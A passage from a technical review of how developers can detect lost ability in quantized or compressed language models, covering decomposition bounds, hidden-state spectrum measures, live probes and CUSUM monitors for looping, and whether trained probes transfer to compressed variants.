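For quantized models, the three-part breakdown nearly always points to shape, so it gives developers little help in deciding what to repair. That help would have made the breakdown worthwhile even without a better ranking. Across 360 measurements, the shape part was typically about 7,700 times the scale part, and was larger in all but five. The scale part is probably so small because models such as Llama and Qwen normalize the final hidden state just before the head, which keeps its length nearly constant.

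The clearest exception is Qwen3-8B-Base at Q2_K on GSM8K, where the RMS length rose from 273 to 318. Even there, the shape part (about 9,400) was larger than the scale part (about 2,000). Lin and Sun suggest that a scale mismatch is a sign of outliers in the activations, which a developer could treat by rescaling the affected channels or storing them at higher precision.

When the shape part is large, PRISM suggests giving more bits to the layers that cause the distortion. But it can't identify those layers, because it reads only the final hidden state, after the errors from every layer have combined. The developer would still need layer-by-layer tests like those of Zhou and colleagues.

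The head term concerns a specific component, so it can be reduced by rounding the head less or not at all. But a large head term doesn't mean that the head causes much of the loss. For Qwen3-8B-Base at Q6_K on SQuAD, the head term is 77.4 of the total bound of 104.3, yet the whole loss gap is 0.021. In *Quantization improvements for k_quants*, a set of changes to the llama.cpp software that creates GGUF files, Kawrakow (2023) tried storing the head at 8 bits instead of 6. Perplexity improved by about 0.003 for one 7-billion-parameter Llama model and got worse by about 0.003 for another.

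Kawrakow's notes also explain why the head term in the MMLU table stays near 19 from Q6_K down to Q2_K. All these formats normally store the head at 6 bits, however few bits the other weights get. The head term therefore contributes almost nothing to the ranking of GGUF variants below 8 bits.

Rounding the output head to 4 bits can raise the loss a lot, depending on the model. *ARCHead* (2026) rounded only the head of Qwen3-8B-Base, which raised the loss by 0.017 at 8 bits and by 0.140 at 4 bits. A correction designed around the model's activations cut the 4-bit increase to 0.007 without taking up more space. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) compared heads of similar size in four models. With a 4-bit head, perplexity stayed within 1.1% of the original in three of them but rose from 11.65 to 30.94 in Phi-4-mini. With an 8-bit head, Phi-4-mini's perplexity was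 11.75. A developer can check whether the head is the problem by rounding only the head and measuring the loss.

Lin and Sun tested a remedy only for shape, and only for fine-tuning. To discourage LoRA fine-tuning from distorting the hidden states, their regularizer adds a penalty proportional to $1-\Omega$, measured on 32 reference texts, to the training loss. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how much its loss changed on the five other benchmarks. The average change was 0.843 without a penalty, 0.764 when they mixed the reference texts into the training, and 0.681 with the regularizer. The regularizer did not reduce the change in the three other combinations of model and training task. The average rose slightly for Llama trained on BBQ, a test of social bias (from 0.179 to 0.195), and for Qwen3-8B-Base trained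 on TruthfulQA (from 0.263 to 0.270), and it stayed at 0.112 for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on BBQ. They did not test any of the suggested repairs on a quantized model.

### Loss and correct answers

Tests with teacher forcing don't show whether the ranking holds on text that the variant writes itself. Lin and Sun checked this with 12 variants of Llama-3.1-8B. Each variant continued 100 GSM8K prompts for up to 128 tokens, always choosing the most likely token, and both the variant and the original then scored the result. The bound ranked the loss gaps with a correlation of 0.947, compared with 0.958 for the teacher-forced version on the same prompts.

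This is reassuring about the method but provides little evidence about reasoning. The variant's loss on its own text is low almost by definition, because it picked the most likely tokens. The gap therefore measures how improbable those tokens are under the original model. It can be large for a correct solution in unusual wording and small for a fluent solution with one wrong digit. Lin and Sun did not check whether the final answers were correct.

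Even on reference text, a larger rise in loss need not mean a larger drop in accuracy. If the probability of the right option falls from 90% to 60%, the loss rises by 0.41, but the model still answers correctly. If there are only two options and the probability of the right one falls from 51% to 49%, the loss rises by 0.04 and the model answers incorrectly.

In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) measured the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in many of the same GGUF formats, so the results can be roughly compared with PRISM's for that model.

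| Variant | Benchmark | PRISM bound | Loss gap | Original's accuracy | Variant's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | MMLU | 148.6 | 0.105 | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| Q3_K_M | MMLU | 219.8 | 0.031 | 63.5% | 62.0% |
| Q4_K_M | GSM8K | 87.7 | 0.003 | 77.6% | 77.4% |
| Q3_K_M | GSM8K | 134.8 | 0.022 | 77.6% | 73.2% |

The bound ranks the two formats correctly on both benchmarks, but neither the bound nor the loss gap indicates how many answers a variant will get wrong. A loss gap of 0.105 on MMLU accompanied an accuracy drop of about one point, while a gap of 0.022 on GSM8K accompanied a drop of more than four. A GSM8K solution is about 100 tokens long, so averaging the loss over its tokens hides an error at one decisive step. A developer who used a threshold of, for example, 140 on the bound for both benchmarks would reject the Q4_K_M variant on MMLU but accept the Q3_K_M variant on GSM8K.

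Variants with the same loss can also differ in accuracy. Three of Kurt's 5-bit variants had a perplexity of 7.43 on Wikipedia text, but their GSM8K scores were 75.7%, 78.5% and 79.1%. Chance may account for part of that spread, since two of them beat the original model's 77.6%. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) made a more controlled comparison on Llama-3.2-3B with rounded activations, which had a retrieval score of 0.419. Restoring 8-bit activations in the 30 attention heads most important for retrieving information from the context raised that score by 0.024, while restoring them in 30 random heads raised it by 0.008. Perplexity was 8.81 in both cases.

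## Measures that need only the compressed model

Drift scores and PRISM both require running the original model, which may be too large for the developer's hardware or unavailable because its publisher released only the compressed files. The developer can then measure only the compressed model's hidden states and compare them with some idea of what is normal. Most measures of this kind summarize the spectrum of the hidden states. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from uncompressed models, and the studies disagree about whether a high or a low rank is a good sign. None of the studies tested whether the spectrum predicts lost ability in a model compressed after training.

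### Computing the spectrum

The calculation needs prompts but no answers. The developer runs the variant on $M$ prompts, takes the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each, subtracts the mean, and stacks the results into an $M \times d$ matrix $F$. Dividing each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix $F^\top F/M$ by the sum of them all gives shares $p_i$, which lead to three summaries:

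$$S=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad \text{effective rank}=e^{S},\qquad \text{participation ratio}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

$S$ is the matrix entropy. The participation ratio also counts directions, but gives less weight to the small ones. A fourth summary is the decay rate, the exponent $a$ in $\lambda_i\propto i^{-a}$, which comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of $\lambda_i$ and $i$. A larger $a$ means a steeper spectrum and usually a lower effective rank. (WeightWatcher's $\alpha$ runs the other way and is smaller for a steeper spectrum.)

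The earlier example of true and false statements shows what these summaries can miss. The first coordinate of each hidden state encodes the subject as ±4, and the second encodes the truth value as ±1, so the eigenvalues are 16 and 1. The table shows three kinds of damage, assuming many such statements and normally distributed noise. The last column shows how often the sign of the second coordinate matches the truth value.

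| Change to the hidden states | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Truth value read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16, 1 | 1.25 | 100% |
| Noise of variance 1 added to both coordinates | 17, 2 | 1.40 | 84% |
| Second coordinate set to zero | 16, 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Second coordinate replaced by noise of variance 1 | 16, 1 | 1.25 | 50% |

Damage can raise the effective rank, lower it or leave it unchanged. The variant in the last row has completely lost the truth value but has the same spectrum as the intact model, because eigenvalues measure how much the hidden states vary, not whether that variation is related to the prompt.

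### Rank in uncompressed models

In 2024, Wei, Tan and colleagues proposed Diff-eRank, an early measure of this type for language models. It is the effective rank of a model's hidden states before training, when its weights are random, minus the effective rank after training. A larger reduction is considered better, on the theory that training removes redundant information. Diff-eRank increased with model size and correlated well with loss and accuracy. However, the first term is the same for all variants of a single model, so a variant whose hidden states had collapsed onto one direction would get the best possible score.

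Later work found that rank does not fall steadily as a model improves. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used 15,000 web texts to measure effective rank and decay rate at successive points in the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. Effective rank dropped sharply while the learning rate was ramping up, then grew two- to threefold as the models learned common short phrases, and later fell again. In the Pythia models, accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose during both the growth in rank and the later fall. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA came during the later fall.

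Training after pretraining also changed the rank in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning on instructions and then on human preferences raised it, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. After the reinforcement learning, the model was more likely than before to solve a competition problem within 16 attempts, but less likely to solve one within 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model trying a narrower range of solutions.

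In an experiment more directly relevant to compression, they kept only the ten directions with the most variance. SciQ accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5% for Pythia-1B and from 97.0% to 15.5% for OLMo-2-7B, while guessing would score about 25%. Removing the top directions instead had little effect. The models evidently relied on many low-variance directions, where a given amount of rounding noise is largest relative to the signal.

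In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compared eight different models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each model on 100 general-purpose texts, cut to between 20 and 150 tokens, and recorded its highest effective rank and participation ratio at any length. They also recorded its lowest average next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's predictions are and is separate from matrix entropy. All three measures correlated negatively with scores on three benchmarks, so the better models tended to be more confident and have more compact hidden states. But the nine correlations ranged from about −0.32 to −0.75, and only one was statistically significant, even without correcting for multiple tests.

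The correlations were stronger on two tasks that Chakraborty and colleagues designed to match their measures. In one, the model picks the meaning of an ambiguous word that fits a hint. In the other, it continues a pattern such as DYDYDY. Scores on the pattern task correlated at −0.79 with participation ratio and −0.71 with effective rank, and the relationship remained after they controlled for model size. However, the scoring counts matching symbols regardless of order, so a model that answers YDY instead of DYD gets every position wrong but still receives two-thirds of the marks.

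The measurements also depend heavily on the setup. With ten texts, the ranking by participation ratio had almost no correlation with the ranking from 1,000 texts (Spearman 0.05). With 100 texts, the correlation was at least 0.98 for all three measures. The values were less stable than the rankings, and participation ratios differed by up to a factor of three between text collections. A developer who has the original model can run both models on the same prompts. Without it, they need a published normal value measured with the same prompts, text lengths and layer.

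The choice of layer matters because, in the middle layers of all eight models, nearly all the variance lay along a single direction. An alarm for collapsed representations based on one of those layers would reject all eight models, even though they work.

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that an unexpected rise in effective rank or participation ratio could serve as an early warning in deployment, but did not test this. They ran a 4-bit Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on their two tasks, and it did about as well as the best smaller Qwen models. They did not report its internal measurements or compare it with the uncompressed original.

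### Rounding noise raises rank before collapse lowers it

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, explain why quantization should initially raise the stable rank. A simplified version of their argument treats rounding as adding an error matrix $E$ to an $m\times n$ matrix $A$. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance $B$, the cross terms cancel on average:

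$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A+E)^\top(A+E)\big]=A^\top A+mB\,I.$$

Rounding therefore adds roughly the same amount, $c=mB$, to every squared singular value. The stable rank changes from $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$ to

$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2+nc}{\sigma_1^2+c},$$

which is larger unless all the singular values were already equal. For the earlier matrix with singular values (4, 2, 1, 1), adding 1 to each square raises the stable rank from 1.375 to 26/17, or 1.53. The largest square grows by 6%, while the smallest ones double. Huang and colleagues call this spectral flattening.

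The paper tested the idea on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, using a simulation of NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format. Rounding raised the stable rank of matrices in the feedforward blocks from 2.52 to 2.71. The largest 30% of singular values changed by about 2–5%, and those in the tail changed by up to 18%. These figures fit the theory if they are relative errors, but one passage in the paper describes them as a shrinking of the largest singular values, which would conflict with the theory. Stable rank also rose in most layers of five other models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

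To argue that quantization always increases the stable rank, Huang and colleagues start from limits on how far each singular value can move, then assume that the small ones grow proportionally more than the large ones. That is likely when the errors resemble independent noise, but it isn't guaranteed for every quantizer, so their proof doesn't establish that the stable rank always increases.

Huang and colleagues saw the later fall in rank when they trained a model with its weights, activations and gradients all rounded to 4 bits. For the first ten training steps, the stable rank was higher than in a 16-bit run, as the theory predicts. It dropped between steps 50 and 100, and by step 100 it was at its minimum possible value of 1.00, compared with 1.08 in the 16-bit run. They attribute the drop to gradient errors that accumulate from step to step.

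A threshold would have to separate 1.00 from 1.08 to detect this collapse. The comparison also comes from the very beginning of training, after about 130 million tokens, and the experiments measured spectra instead of task performance.

The initial rise in stable rank should also occur in models quantized after training, since it requires only noise-like rounding errors. The later fall may not, because post-training quantization doesn't run thousands of updates with rounded gradients. It is not known whether stable rank falls in the 2-bit variants in which Zhou and colleagues found computation collapse. If it does, stable rank would rise under mild quantization and fall below its original value under severe quantization. An alarm for low stable rank would then miss the mild damage, an alarm for high stable rank would miss the collapse, and both would miss some badly damaged variants whose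 stable rank is close to the original value.

### Rank and the output head

A spectrum also doesn't show which directions the output head uses. Rotating every hidden state leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but changes the logits, unless the head is rotated to match. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Weilun Xu, 2026) introduced Subspace PGA, which tests whether the distances between a layer's hidden states align better with the subspace the head uses than with random subspaces of the same size.

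In seven Pythia models and three from other families, the alignment peaked at 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random baseline. During training, models with hidden states of up to 1024 numbers gradually lost this alignment in their late layers, while those with 2048 or more kept it. The loss came from a few dominant directions that had turned away from the ones the head uses, and removing those dominant directions restored the alignment. According to Weilun Xu, neither spectral metrics nor loss curves distinguish the two groups.

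This is a good reason not to use a spectrum to measure how well a model predicts, but it doesn't show that Subspace PGA can detect damage, because the small models' loss kept improving while their alignment declined. The paper, now titled *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tests whether a smaller shift in the logits means a smaller change in the prediction. The title implies that it does not. A small change in the logits can reverse the model's choice, as in the earlier two-token example.

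Two other papers make it harder to define a normal rank. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the part of the hidden state used for prediction has a low effective rank, which stays about the same as models grow. The extra dimensions of larger models mostly go to the rest of the hidden state, so total rank can change a lot without any change in the part used for prediction. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that effective rank depends strongly on training choices such as batch size and weight decay, and that no geometric metric it examined reliably predicted downstream performance.

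*Collapse-Aware Regularization for Reliable Reasoning Under Distribution Shift* (Vo and Nguyen, 2026) provides the best evidence for monitoring rank. Its score combines the effective rank of each layer's hidden states with the average cosine similarity between those states. Vo and Nguyen computed the score on familiar problems and used it to predict errors on unfamiliar ones, such as harder problems or ones built from different templates. Across four reasoning benchmarks and three transformer models, the score correlated more strongly with these errors than validation loss or standard confidence measures did. Using it to choose between checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) also improved performance on the unfamiliar problems.

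These results are compatible with the negative ones, because checkpoints from one training run share an architecture and most of their training history. Variants of one model share these too, so the method is worth testing on them. But Vo and Nguyen treat low rank and high cosine similarity as signs of trouble, and independent rounding noise raises rank and lowers cosine similarity, so a moderately damaged variant could get a better score than an undamaged one.

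### Following the hidden states through an answer

All the measures above use hidden states from fixed text. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, instead record the last layer's hidden state at each step as the model writes an answer. They treat the sequence as a path, or trajectory, and compute a "reasoning health" score without checking whether the answer is correct:

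$$\mathcal H=\log(D_{\text{world}})\cdot\frac{V}{e^{0.1\,D_{\text{stim}}}}.$$

$D_{\text{stim}}$ is the trajectory's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby points differ. Ma and colleagues estimate it from each point's 20 nearest neighbours. $D_{\text{world}}$ is the same quantity for the table of token embeddings. $V$, the "information volume", measures how widely the trajectory spreads. For an answer of $T$ tokens whose centred hidden states are the columns of $Z$,

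$$V=\tfrac12\log\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{T}ZZ^\top\Big)=\tfrac12\sum_i\log(1+d\lambda_i),$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the trajectory's covariance matrix. A high score requires a trajectory that has few dimensions locally but still spreads widely. The score therefore allows for the possibility that hidden states can be either too scattered or too compressed.

Ma and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on questions from the "Other" category of MMLU. The models could write up to 15,000 tokens per answer. Intrinsic dimension alone did not reliably predict reasoning performance, but the full score's Spearman correlation with published results exceeded 0.9 on every benchmark.

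Model size could explain much of that correlation. The formula for $V$ includes the hidden-state dimension $d$, which is usually greater in larger models, and larger models usually do better on benchmarks. Ma and colleagues compared the full score with simpler versions of it but not with parameter count, which would probably also rank such a wide range of models well. Quantized variants of one model all have the same $d$, and $D_{\text{world}}$ changes only if the quantizer alters the embedding table, so the score would have to distinguish these variants mainly by their trajectories.

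Answer length is another problem because a longer answer can spread over more directions, which raises $V$. A variant that writes more than its original, as Migdał's 2-bit variant did, could therefore look healthier. Ma and colleagues propose using their score to study the effects of compression, but they did not compare any original with its variant. The distilled models in their sample are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, not compressed versions of Qwen.

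The score also saves less work than the other measures because it requires complete written answers. Once a variant has answered the MMLU questions, the developer can measure its accuracy directly by marking the answers against the published key.

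## Warnings while the model is generating

The reasoning-health score of Ma and colleagues can be computed only from a complete answer. A live monitor gives a score at every token, so the software that runs the model can intervene before the answer is finished. Researchers have mostly tested such monitors on uncompressed models and on failures that are easier to define than faulty reasoning, such as endless repetition.

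### A probe that reads every token

Many live monitors are linear probes. De Negri and colleagues compute the score of token $t$ from its hidden state $h_t$ at one layer:

$$s_t=\sigma\big(w^\top \mathrm{LN}(h_t)+b\big).$$

LN rescales the hidden state to a standard mean and spread, and $\sigma$ maps the result of the whole calculation to a value between 0 and 1. The vector $w$ holds one learned weight for each entry of the hidden state, and $b$ is a learned constant. The monitor raises its first alarm at the first token whose score reaches the threshold.

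To get training labels, the researchers sampled answers from uncompressed Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts on maths, code, instruction following and medicine. Answers could run to 4,096 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 read every answer that hit this limit, decided whether it had fallen into a loop and, if so, quoted where the loop began. Human reviewers then checked all of these answers in the test sets. They confirmed at least 97% of the loops for each model and kept the quoted starting point in 74% to 92% of the confirmed cases.

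The onset of a loop is the first token of its first pass, before anything has been repeated. The probe's training target is 0 until 256 tokens before the onset and 1 from then on, so the probe learns to react before the repetition is visible. An alarm could stop the answer, restart it from an earlier point or steer the hidden states in another direction. De Negri and colleagues leave these interventions to future work.

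### Good classification, late alarms

Their protocol, PREWARN, sets the alarm threshold before testing, here allowing at most 5% false alarms on validation data, and then compares the first alarm in each test answer with the onset of looping. The early-warning rate is the share of first alarms in looping answers that came before the onset. In the table, "early" is this rate, and "AUROC" measures how well each monitor separates finished looping answers from healthy ones.

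| Monitor | Apertus AUROC | Apertus early | Llama AUROC | Llama early | Mistral AUROC | Mistral early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.999 | 66% | 0.999 | 59% | 0.992 | 26% |
| Answer has hit the length limit | 0.999 | 0% | 0.999 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Share of repeated phrases | 0.982 | 30% | 0.995 | 36% | 0.998 | 20% |
| Share of repeated tokens | 0.998 | 27% | 0.998 | 36% | 0.997 | 20% |
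| Low next-token entropy | 0.997 | 11% | 0.966 | 12% | 0.993 | 8% |
| Random alarms | 0.890 | 25% | 0.881 | 34% | 0.903 | 17% |

The frozen probe reads the hidden states of the unmodified model. Its median first alarm came 172 tokens before onset on Apertus and 137 before on Llama, but 108 after on Mistral. None of the text or confidence measures warned much more often than random alarms. Random alarms have a high AUROC because looping answers are long and give the alarms more chances to go off, but they went off in only about a third of the loops.

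AUROC is calculated from only the highest token score in each answer, wherever that token is, so it doesn't measure whether an alarm comes before the onset. De Negri and colleagues showed this by altering the scores of working probes in two ways, neither of which changed the AUROC. When they shuffled the scores within each answer, about 95% of first alarms came before the onset. When they kept only the highest score, the early-warning rate dropped to 1% or 2%.

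Even the frozen probe's result on Apertus would be awkward to act on. Of about 3,650 test answers, 116 looped. The probe raised an alarm in all of them, and in about 76 it did so in time. But it also raised an alarm in 5.6% of the healthy answers, or roughly 200, so a rule that stopped every flagged answer would have cut off more good answers than loops. Allowing fewer false alarms makes the warnings later. For a probe with extra trained weights in the layers below it, lowering the limit from 5% to 1% cut the early-warning rate on Apertus from 70% to 43%. (These adapted probes flag more tokens than frozen ones, but they barely improve the early-warning rate and need a second forward pass.)

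The warnings also depended on the type of task. On programming contests and medical questions, which the training data did not include, the frozen probe's early-warning rate fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. The false-alarm rate also fell below 1%, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. A lower threshold might have recovered some warnings, but a developer would need labelled answers from the new tasks to set it.

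Part of the signal may be the length of the answer. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy answer would have ended, and the probes flag healthy answers more often the longer those answers run. This could cause false warnings on compressed models, which sometimes write more than the original model without failing.

The study is mainly about repetition. People can agree on which token starts a loop, and everything in the answer after that point is useless. But a model can fail without looping, as when a variant drops a minus sign and then writes a fluent, well-organized solution. The pruned Mistral model described earlier did start to ramble, but only after it had given a valid answer.

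### Reasoning that never ends

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) tests a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 200 AIME problems. The model was still reasoning after 10,000 tokens on 43.5% of the problems. It got 11.5% of those right, compared with 96.5% of the rest.

In a second run, Oladri and colleagues trained probes to predict from an early hidden state whether the reasoning would end, and compared them with a classifier that used only the entropy of the predictions, the amount of repetition and the number of tokens. The probes did better at eight of nine checkpoints between 50 and 300 tokens. Their largest lead came at 50 tokens, with an AUROC of 0.615 against 0.541. The average lead was 0.035, which could be chance (p = 0.063), and Oladri and colleagues judge the probes too inaccurate for production use. They also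 replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, which slightly inflates the figures, because even a useless probe would average above 0.5.

The probe may have been detecting hard problems rather than failures in progress. AIME papers have 15 problems, which get harder towards the end. In the first run, problems 11 to 15 accounted for 41 of the 87 endless answers but only 18 of the 113 that finished. Predicting "endless" for those five problems and "finished" for the others would have given an AUROC of about 0.66 without any access to the model. Users' questions don't come sorted by difficulty, but a fair baseline would at least include the text of the problem.

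Other reasoning failures may not have an identifiable onset. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tried to predict wrong answers from token probabilities alone, using either the first 128 to 2,048 tokens or the whole solution. For some combinations of model and benchmark, an early portion predicted failure better than the whole solution did, which they interpret as the model committing to a wrong approach. For others, uncertainty built up throughout, and the full text gave the best prediction. Their predictions about these two patterns held in 20 of 23 combinations. In the second pattern, an earlier warning is necessarily less reliable. Even in the first, the "commitment point" describes a whole set of answers, so it doesn't give the onset within an individual answer, which PREWARN requires.

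### Adding up weak evidence

One odd word can set off a probe that reacts to a single token. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by adding up evidence over time. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its monitor uses the output probabilities and the chosen tokens, not the hidden states.

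Every 32 tokens, the monitor scores the latest 64 for uncertainty, repeated phrases, growing confidence in those phrases and sudden changes in entropy. It compares the score with those of reference answers at a similar position. The result, $q_j$, is roughly the share of reference windows that scored at least as high. The monitor then updates a running total $S_j$:

$$e_j=\frac14\sum_{\gamma\in\{0.1,\,0.3,\,0.5,\,0.7\}}\gamma\,q_j^{\gamma-1},\qquad S_j=\max(0,S_{j-1})+\log e_j.$$

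A typical window, with $q_j=0.5$, lowers the total by 0.58, while a window as unusual as the top 1% raises it by 1.69. The alarm threshold on MATH-500 was 11.43, so seven such unusual windows in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. Because the formula replaces a negative total with zero before adding the next window, a long uneventful start can't offset unusual windows later.

After an alarm, the software goes back to roughly where the evidence began to build up, plus a margin of 64 tokens, and deletes everything after that point. It also restores the stored attention results to their state at that point. The model then continues with a penalty on repetition and a ban on the suspect phrases.

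Over three runs of MATH-500, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4% with the intervention, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 2.8 points. The intervention corrected 53 wrong answers but made 28 correct ones wrong, and the model generated 5% more tokens. Intervening at random points left accuracy at 54.6%, though this control intervened less than half as often. On Omni-MATH, a harder benchmark, accuracy did not improve (16.7% before and 16.6% after). The monitor raised an alarm in only 4.6% of those answers, compared with 22.6% on MATH-500. Ettifouri and colleagues suggest that the model's errors on the harder problems came more from a lack of ability than from loops and drift.

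What the model does after an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. In one run, a model that went back but didn't change how it continued scored 54.0%, below the unmonitored model's 55.2%. Generating five answers and taking the most common one scored 70.0% but used nearly five times as many tokens. The study did not run the unquantized model, so it doesn't show whether the alarms caught damage from quantization or weaknesses the 1.5-billion-parameter model already had.

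A CUSUM rule can also use hidden states. According to De Negri and colleagues, *Circular Reasoning* (2026) adds up per-sentence scores from a classifier of last-layer states. The rule warned before 64% to 76% of loops, but had false-alarm rates of 24% to 34%.

### Distance from correct reasoning

The probes above need examples of failure. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *REMA*, instead measure how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of correct answers. At each layer, they average the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer. They then take the mean distance from this average to its nearest neighbours among the correct answers. An answer diverges at the first layer where this distance satisfies

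$$D^{\,l}>\mu^l+2\sigma^l,$$

where $\mu^l$ and $\sigma^l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same distance among correct answers at layer $l$.

Wrong answers were farther away than correct ones in every model and task that Li and colleagues report. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the average distance was 33.4 for wrong answers and 25.2 for correct ones. But the model's accuracy was only 22%, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Liu and colleagues tested scored 91% on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its text exactly matched the reference, so many of the "wrong" answers may have been right but worded differently, in which case the distance would partly measure format.

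REMA also works only after the model has finished answering, because it computes an average over the complete answer. The divergence point it finds is a layer, not a position in the text. A live version would have to compare each partial answer with similarly long portions of correct answers, which Li and colleagues did not try.

### Moving a probe to a compressed model

A developer who has trained a probe on the original model may want to reuse it on every variant. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that a tiny drift in the hidden states can ruin such a probe. They trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from a model's final hidden states, each scaled to length 1, and then added random noise to those states. At a noise level of 0.02, AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance level. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%,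 so a developer monitoring confidence would have noticed little.

The drift was much larger than the rotation of about 1 degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe, however. Their formula adds noise of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of about $0.02\sqrt{896}=0.60$. Adding it turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees and leaves a cosine similarity of 0.86. In Lin and Sun's MMLU tests, Llama's 4-bit variants had similarities of 0.91 to 0.98, and the 2-bit variant had 0.78. The collapse thus corresponds to more drift than 4-bit rounding usually causes. Shifting every hidden state by the same vector reportedly destroyed the classifier too, which is hard to explain because such a shift adds the same amount to every score of a linear classifier and should hardly change the order of the scores. The experiment did not include a real quantized model.

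*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested real ones and found far less damage. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to recognize harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal data, and to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Duan then applied the probes, without retraining them, to the hidden states of changed versions of the same models.

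| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Probes losing 0.05 or more | Probes ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit BitsAndBytes | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The quantization rows cover 840 measurements but only seven quantized models, and no pruned or low-rank variants, because Duan repeated each test over several layers, tasks and training samples. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a variant could raise all the scores and set off many more false alarms at the same threshold without changing these figures. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything.

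Most of the information that the probes lost after fine-tuning was still in the hidden states, since probes retrained on the fine-tuned models recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan also repaired the probes without labels by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and fitting a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. A variant retrained after pruning may need a similar repair. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), further reinforcement learning on code lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792.

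A developer can also train the probe directly on the compressed variant. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) did this for 4-bit versions of three models and separated true from false answers with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00. However, the benchmarks supplied both the true and the false answers, so the probes detected false statements in text the models were given. That is easier to arrange than detecting a model's own mistakes as it generates them.

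Once the variant starts to write, its text changes probes' verdicts more than the rounding itself does. Khatri (2026) shows this in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* with weights kept at 16 bits or more. Khatri ran the same models at different numerical precisions and batch sizes (the number of inputs processed together) and checked whether probes for sentiment and spam gave the same verdicts. At the end of the prompt, 0.08% of the verdicts changed, compared with 2.8% at the twentieth generated token. The rate was 0.15% where both runs had chosen the same tokens at every recorded position, and 12.9% where they had not. Such small numerical differences may also explain why Oladri and colleagues' two runs left 87 and 76 of the same 200 problems unfinished, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

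Methods based on nearest neighbours, such as REMA, are more sensitive to small numerical differences. When Khatri changed only the batch size at 16-bit precision (bfloat16), the ten nearest neighbours of a hidden state overlapped by 95% at the prompt but by only 45% at the twentieth token.

Quantization to 4 bits disturbs the model more than a change of batch size does, so a variant's text will usually diverge from the original's early in a long solution. The probe's output may then correctly differ between the two models, because their answers differ. Comparing alarms on the two models therefore can't show whether the probe still works. The developer needs to test it on the variant's own answers, with the failures labeled.

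## Whether loss, answer margins and small tests do as well

The forward pass that produces hidden states for a monitor also produces the model's loss. The developer can also measure how far the compressed model's predictions have shifted if they have the original model's output probabilities, and can give it a short test if they have an answer key. An internal measure is worth using only if it adds information that these simpler measures don't provide.

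### Ranking variants from eight texts

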